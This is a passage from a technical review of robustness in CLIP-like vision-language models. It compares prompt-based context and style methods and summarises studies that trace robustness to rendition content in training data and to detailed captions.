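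Write *s*(*y*, *z*) for the similarity between the image and a prompt that names class *y* and context *z*, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". The method computes

$$p(z) = \frac{\sum_y e^{s(y,z)/T}}{\sum_{y,z'} e^{s(y,z')/T}}, \qquad p(y) = \sum_z p(z)\,\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y',z)}}$$

The formula on the left gives the probability of each context, and the one on the right averages the class predictions, weighted by these probabilities. The temperature *T* is usually 3 or 5, which spreads the weight over more contexts in case the context CLIP ranks as most likely is wrong.

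The two-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose "on water" sets the first coordinate of both prompts to 0.4, so that "landbird on water" is at (0.4, 0.6) and "waterbird on water" is at (0.4, −0.6). The image of a landbird on water, at (0.7, 0.3), then scores 0.46 with the first prompt and 0.10 with the second. The water adds 0.28 to both scores, so it no longer favours either bird. "Landbird" leads by 0.36, as it did after removing a pure background direction, but this method leaves the image embedding unchanged.

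In this idealised case, the wrong background would work equally well, as long as both prompts name the same one. With "on land" in both prompts, the scores are −0.10 and −0.46, and the lead is again 0.36.

An and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. They altered ImageNet pictures in 13 ways, for example by turning them upside down or adding fog, and named the alteration in the prompt. Naming it correctly raised accuracy by an average of 1.16 points, naming it wrongly by 0.57, and adding random characters by 0.64, so about half of the gain doesn't depend on describing the alteration correctly. When CLIP inferred the alteration itself, the gain was 1.17 points.

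The method also helps on the shifted versions of ImageNet. Accuracy is in percent for ViT-B/16.

| Prompts | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "a photo of a [class]" | 66.7 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| Average of 80 templates | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| PerceptionCLIP, four kinds of context | 68.7 | 62.3 | 78.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |

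PerceptionCLIP gains 2.0 points on ordinary ImageNet and 4.4 on renditions over the single template, so it adds robustness. But averaging 80 templates, some of which name a medium such as sculpture, already provides most of this improvement, and PerceptionCLIP adds 0.4 to 1.4 points over the 80 templates.

On Waterbirds, the results depend on the list of backgrounds. With only "on land" and "on water", worst-group accuracy hardly changed for ViT-L/14 (44.6% to 44.9%) and fell for ViT-B/16 (26.8% to 16.1%). With more backgrounds, such as "in forest", it rose to 61.1% for ViT-L/14 and 41.1% for ViT-B/16. Average accuracy fell in all four cases, by 1.5 to 4.4 points. Adila and colleagues tried a cruder version, choosing the best match among the four combinations of bird and background, and worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 fell from 27.3% to 10.4%. The background evidently does not cancel as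 neatly with real prompts as it does in the example.

### Should a model discard style or use it?

The case for removing style is that it can then no longer mislead the classifier. *SHED* (2026) argues that images carry both class and style while class names carry only the class, so an image's style can pull it towards the wrong name. It removes style from both the image and the class name before comparing them. Removing style also doesn't require the model to recognise the style of each test image, which CLIP does imperfectly. In An and colleagues' tests, CLIP correctly identified whether an image had a given alteration about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

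The premise about class names is doubtful, though, since Chuang and colleagues found that "landbird" is closer to land than to water. On the text side, *SHED* subtracts the average of all class vectors from each one. This lowers every class's score for a given image by the same amount, so the subtraction alone cannot change which class scores highest. Any improvement has to come from rescaling or from the changes to the image features.

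Removing style always removes some content too, which is part of the case for using style instead. A background can also be real evidence. A blurred bird on the open sea is probably a waterbird, and a model that ignores the sea loses a good clue. This may be one reason RoboShot lowered average accuracy with ViT-L/14. But PerceptionCLIP lowered it too, and using a true description instead of a false one helped by only about 0.6 points.

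DoP, Chen and colleagues' method, both generates styles and names them. PromptStyler trains one classifier on all its style words, whereas DoP tunes the word that best fits the test image and names it in every class prompt. DoP averages 82.0% with ViT-B/16, compared with PromptStyler's original 80.8%, but PromptStyler does better with ViT-L/14, at 83.9% against 83.3%.

So neither approach is clearly more accurate. Leaving style in the features has the practical advantage that a user can still ignore it for one task and use it for another, while an encoder that has discarded it cannot recover it. The methods also differ in what they require:

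| Method | Names of styles or contexts | Images needed beforehand | Extra work for each test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStyler | None | None | None |
| LADS | Current and expected styles | Labelled images in one style | None |
| Projection with calibration | Spurious properties | None | None |
| RoboShot | A language model suggests them | None | A few vector operations |
| Spurious Feature Eraser | None | None, or unrelated reference images | Prompt tuning, sometimes segmentation |
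| PerceptionCLIP | A list of possible contexts | None | Comparison with more prompts |
| DoP | None | None | Prompt tuning |

All of these methods need the class names. Prompt tuning needs by far the most compute because it calculates gradients for every image, while the additional prompts for PerceptionCLIP can be encoded once and stored. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's CLIP encoders from 2021, so they do not show how much any of the methods would improve SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder.

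## How much robustness comes from the training data

CLIP-like models may recognise sketches and paintings mainly because they trained on millions of them. If so, adding drawings to the training data could do more for robustness than separating content from style afterwards. Several groups have tested this by training CLIP-like models on data they controlled.

### Five possible causes

CLIP has much higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet classifiers, and it differs from them in at least five ways. It trains on more images and more varied ones, learns from captions, uses a contrastive loss, and classifies with text prompts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

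To isolate the effect of captions, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" uses 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the images, this text includes the name of the class. The paper compares a CLIP model trained on the images and text with an ordinary classifier that has the same image encoder and was trained on the same images and their labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model had roughly the same shifted accuracy at a given ordinary accuracy, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

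This comparison could have missed a small benefit. The CLIP model with the fullest captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet but 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a difference on sketches would have been hard to detect.

A second experiment kept the varied images and removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues took an image encoder trained with SimCLR on the images in YFCC15M, without their captions. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was therefore close to CLIP's, although it had no text encoder.

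The other three differences mattered little. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the images changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. In over a hundred experiments with prompts, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would, and random guesses also lower accuracy.

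Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the variety of its training images, but their experiments do not show which kind of variety matters.

### Removing the most similar images

CLIP's robustness may come from near copies of the test images in its web training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% on duplicated ones.

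To test whether such matches explain CLIP's robustness, they combined ImageNet with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R. They then trained a new ViT-B/32 on each reduced set. Accuracy is in percent.

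| Training images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Those most similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Those most similar to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Those most similar to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

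However, the deletions left most drawings in the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats, so the model could still learn what sketches look like in general.

### Removing nearly all drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed this gap by filtering images by medium. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions such as sketches and paintings have flat or simplified texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images selected for each group belonged there.

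At least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, and a less strict setting raises the share to 13.9%. At least 11 million renditions remained after the 2023 deletions.

The team used the classifiers to build LAION-Natural, a dataset of 57 million natural images, and trained a ViT-B/32 on it. They compared this model with others trained on equally large datasets that included renditions. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The photograph column covers five test sets, including ImageNet and ImageNet-A. The rendition columns cover ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the five DomainNet domains other than real photos. For the last column, the team also filtered the test sets.

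| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was 18.7 points less accurate on them than the model trained on the random sample, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Putting renditions back into the filtered set restored the accuracy (second row), which makes other explanations less likely. But the team did not control which objects appeared in each set, so the added renditions may also have shown more of the tested classes.

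CLAP raised average accuracy on the same five DomainNet domains by 1.5 points. The effect of including drawings in training appears to be about ten times larger, though the comparison is rough because the models and test sets differ.

Exposure to drawings does not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web data. Training on varied photographs was evidently enough to make the model robust to unusual ones.

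The model also learned something about drawings from photographs alone, since 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger datasets, because the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million images, so applying the findings to it is still an extrapolation.

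### Seeing a medium for only some objects

Web training data may include many sketches but none of a particular object. To test whether a model can recognize such a sketch by combining what it learned from other images, Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models on captioned photographs and chosen parts of DomainNet. They tested each model on 15 classes, including lion, banana and saxophone, in one medium at a time, with all 345 DomainNet classes as possible answers.

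The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 image encoder. "Test medium" means the medium of the test images. Only the training data in the last row includes the 15 tested classes in that medium.

| Training images | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost only photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the other media | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
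| Photographs and the test medium | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs and all media | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, with the tested classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other media raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. Clip art and sketches each helped most with the other. Accuracy on paintings hardly improved, perhaps because paintings resemble photographs in their level of detail.

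Adding sketches of the other 330 classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of those 330 classes, the model may learn that a sketch is unlikely to show a saxophone, and so label a sketched saxophone "guitar".

They tested this by replacing the DomainNet sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, more than halfway to the 44.3% the model reached when trained on sketches of those classes. So CLIP can combine a known medium with a known object, but how well it does so depends on which other objects it has seen in that medium.

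This may also explain why accuracy stayed high after the 2023 deletions, which left most other sketches in the data. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it at the scale of the 2023 data. Their training sets had about 0.5 to 10 million images.

Quick drawings were the exception. With all media in training, accuracy was 50.7% on quick drawings of classes the model had seen in that medium and 1.7% on quick drawings of classes it had not. Captions that left out the medium brought the final features closer together but did not close this accuracy gap.

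To see why, Kempf and colleagues traced which neurons mattered most for each class in each medium, and which earlier neurons influenced those most. They call the resulting network a circuit. For the same class, circuits for quick drawings were less similar to those for other media (0.218) than the others were to one another (0.268). If a model recognises quick drawings through partly separate circuits, training on photographs of lions would help it little with quick drawings of lions. The difference is modest, though, and comparing circuits does not prove that it causes the errors.

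### Can captions add robustness?

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that varied images are only part of the explanation, because contrastive training with detailed captions also reduces reliance on spurious cues. They prove this effect for a simplified model with linear encoders and a linear version of the loss.

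Suppose a supervised classifier has to tell cows from another animal. In the training images, nearly all the cows stand on grass, and the other animal nearly always has a different background. The classifier tends to rely on the grass because grass varies much less in appearance than cows do.

A contrastive model also has to match each cow with its own caption. If one caption describes a spotted cow with horns and another a brown calf, the details of the animals help to tell them apart, but grass does not. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting.

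In their model, an image has an object feature *z*<sub>obj</sub>, which averages 1 for cows and −1 for the other animal, and a background feature *z*<sub>bg</sub>, which is close to 1 on grass and −1 elsewhere. Let σ² be the variance of the object feature within a class, and *p* the share of training images with the usual background. If the captions describe everything, the similarity to the "cow" prompt is approximately

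$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{obj}} + (2p-1)\,z_{\text{bg}}$$

The similarity to the other prompt is the same with the sign reversed, so the model predicts "cow" when the sum is positive. With σ² = 1 and *p* close to 1, the object has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. A cow away from grass is then classified correctly if 2*z*<sub>obj</sub> − 1 is positive, which happens 69% of the time. Under the same conditions, a supervised classifier gets at most a third of such images right.

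If the captions describe the object only as "cow", the weight on the object falls from 2 to 1, and accuracy on these images falls from 69% to 50%, the same as guessing. The whole advantage over guessing therefore comes from describing the object in detail. Describing variation within the background, such as the shade of the grass, makes no difference.

The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, lets a model learn about one class from pictures of another. Suppose every training picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees behind them. If the captions mention the bare trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier is given only the label "wolf" for those pictures, which does little to teach it about the trees.

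This works only under fairly demanding conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the spurious cue is twice as strong as the object feature, and that features are half as strong when they appear in other classes. With 1,000 classes, the formula by Xue and colleagues gives perfect accuracy if captions mention each of these other features more than 8.8% of the time, and accuracy of at most 50% if they mention them less often.

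In the paper's example for supervised learning, the cue is ten times as strong as the object feature, and features are a third as strong in other classes. With these values, a supervised classifier scores at most 60%. By the same formula, a contrastive model would need more than 3,584 classes to do better than 50%, even if its captions described everything.

### Testing the theory

Xue and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The task was to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and in training the background colour matched the group 99.5% of the time. Simulated captions that identified the exact digit made the contrastive model more robust than a supervised one. Much of this benefit disappeared when the captions named only the group. Naming the exact shade of the background had almost no effect on robustness.

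They also trained models on two collections of captioned photographs, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested the models on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Contrastive models had higher effective robustness than supervised ones, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced it. In a separate experiment, effective robustness also fell when the loss no longer compared images and captions of the same class.

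The main comparison trained only small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. The contrastive models had higher effective robustness but lower ordinary accuracy, so their accuracy on shifted images was about the same as that of the supervised models.

These results seem to contradict those of Fang and colleagues, who found no benefit from captions on the same images. The two studies used different captions and training methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP was consistently more robust than supervised classifiers when both were trained on similar mixtures of media. Captions may therefore help somewhat, but in none of these experiments did they help as much as adding renditions to the training data does.

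### Detailed captions or captions without style?

The theory by Xue and colleagues supports using detailed captions, whereas the theorem by Cai and colleagues about incomplete captions supports leaving out any factor that will shift. The two recommendations are partly compatible, because a caption such as "a spotted cow with horns" describes the animal in detail but omits the grass.

According to Cai and colleagues, an ideal encoder ignores the grass if captions omit it. In the linear model, however, omitting it changes nothing. The weight on the background in the formula above comes from the correlation between grass in the image and the word "cow" in the caption, and this correlation remains when no caption mentions grass.

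The difference comes from the assumptions. Cai and colleagues assume flexible encoders that have exactly as many output dimensions as there are retained factors and that reach the global minimum of a simplified loss. Such an encoder can match the caption perfectly from the cow alone, and using the grass would make the match worse. Xue and colleagues assume linear encoders, whose similarity scores include every image feature that correlates with the caption.

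Real encoders are flexible but don't reach the ideal minimum, so neither theory describes them exactly. In the ColoredCOCO experiment by Wang and colleagues, the linear model's prediction was closer to the result. The captions named only the object, yet CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.8% when the background colours changed.

The recommendations also conflict when one class's background is another class's object. Leaving the bare trees out of captions about wolves might help a model recognise wolves, but it would remove evidence that trees are not always green. Cai and colleagues note that even when the shifting factors are known, the benefit of leaving them out depends on whether the remaining features keep a stable relationship with the label.

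### What PACS and DomainNet can test

PACS and DomainNet were designed to test models on media they had not seen in training. A model trained on web data has already seen sketches, paintings and clip art. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, but there is little reason to think it contains far fewer drawings than LAION. Gains from CLAP or PromptStyler on these datasets therefore show that the methods help CLIP use what it has already learned about a medium, but they are weak evidence that the methods would help with a new one.

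DomainNet's domain labels are also imperfect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked 1,000 images from its "real" domain and found 111 renditions and another 53 ambiguous images. Of 1,000 images from the painting domain, 101 were natural images. The measured gap between photographs and other media, which CLAP narrowed by 1.2 points, therefore only approximates the true gap.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* proposes testing methods separately on images that CLIP has not learned well. It measures each image's cosine similarity to the correct class prompt before fine-tuning. This similarity strongly predicted whether a fine-tuned model would classify the image correctly, with accuracy ranging from almost zero at low similarity to nearly perfect at high similarity. Similarity to the closest image in LAION-400M was a much weaker predictor.

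The paper used this score to split five standard datasets, including PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. Every method tested did poorly on the low-scoring images, and recent methods did no better on them than older methods. But an image might also score low because it is mislabelled or the object is hard to see, so a low score does not show that the image's medium was missing from the training data.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tries to make familiar images unfamiliar to CLIP by training it until it can no longer distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, which greatly lowers its zero-shot accuracy. After this training, methods that fine-tune a small part of the model helped on data close to what CLIP had been trained on but did worse on less familiar data. The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, improved robustness by keeping the features that record the medium but separating them from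 those used for classification. The unlearning procedure could also damage other features, so a model made to unlearn drawings may still differ from one trained without them.

A cleaner test would be to apply CLAP to the model trained on LAION-Natural and measure its accuracy on renditions. Results on quick drawings suggest the gain would be small. CLAP improved plain CLIP's accuracy on them by only 0.2 points, whereas in experiments by Kempf and colleagues, adding quick drawings of the tested classes to the training data raised accuracy from 1.7% to 51.5%.
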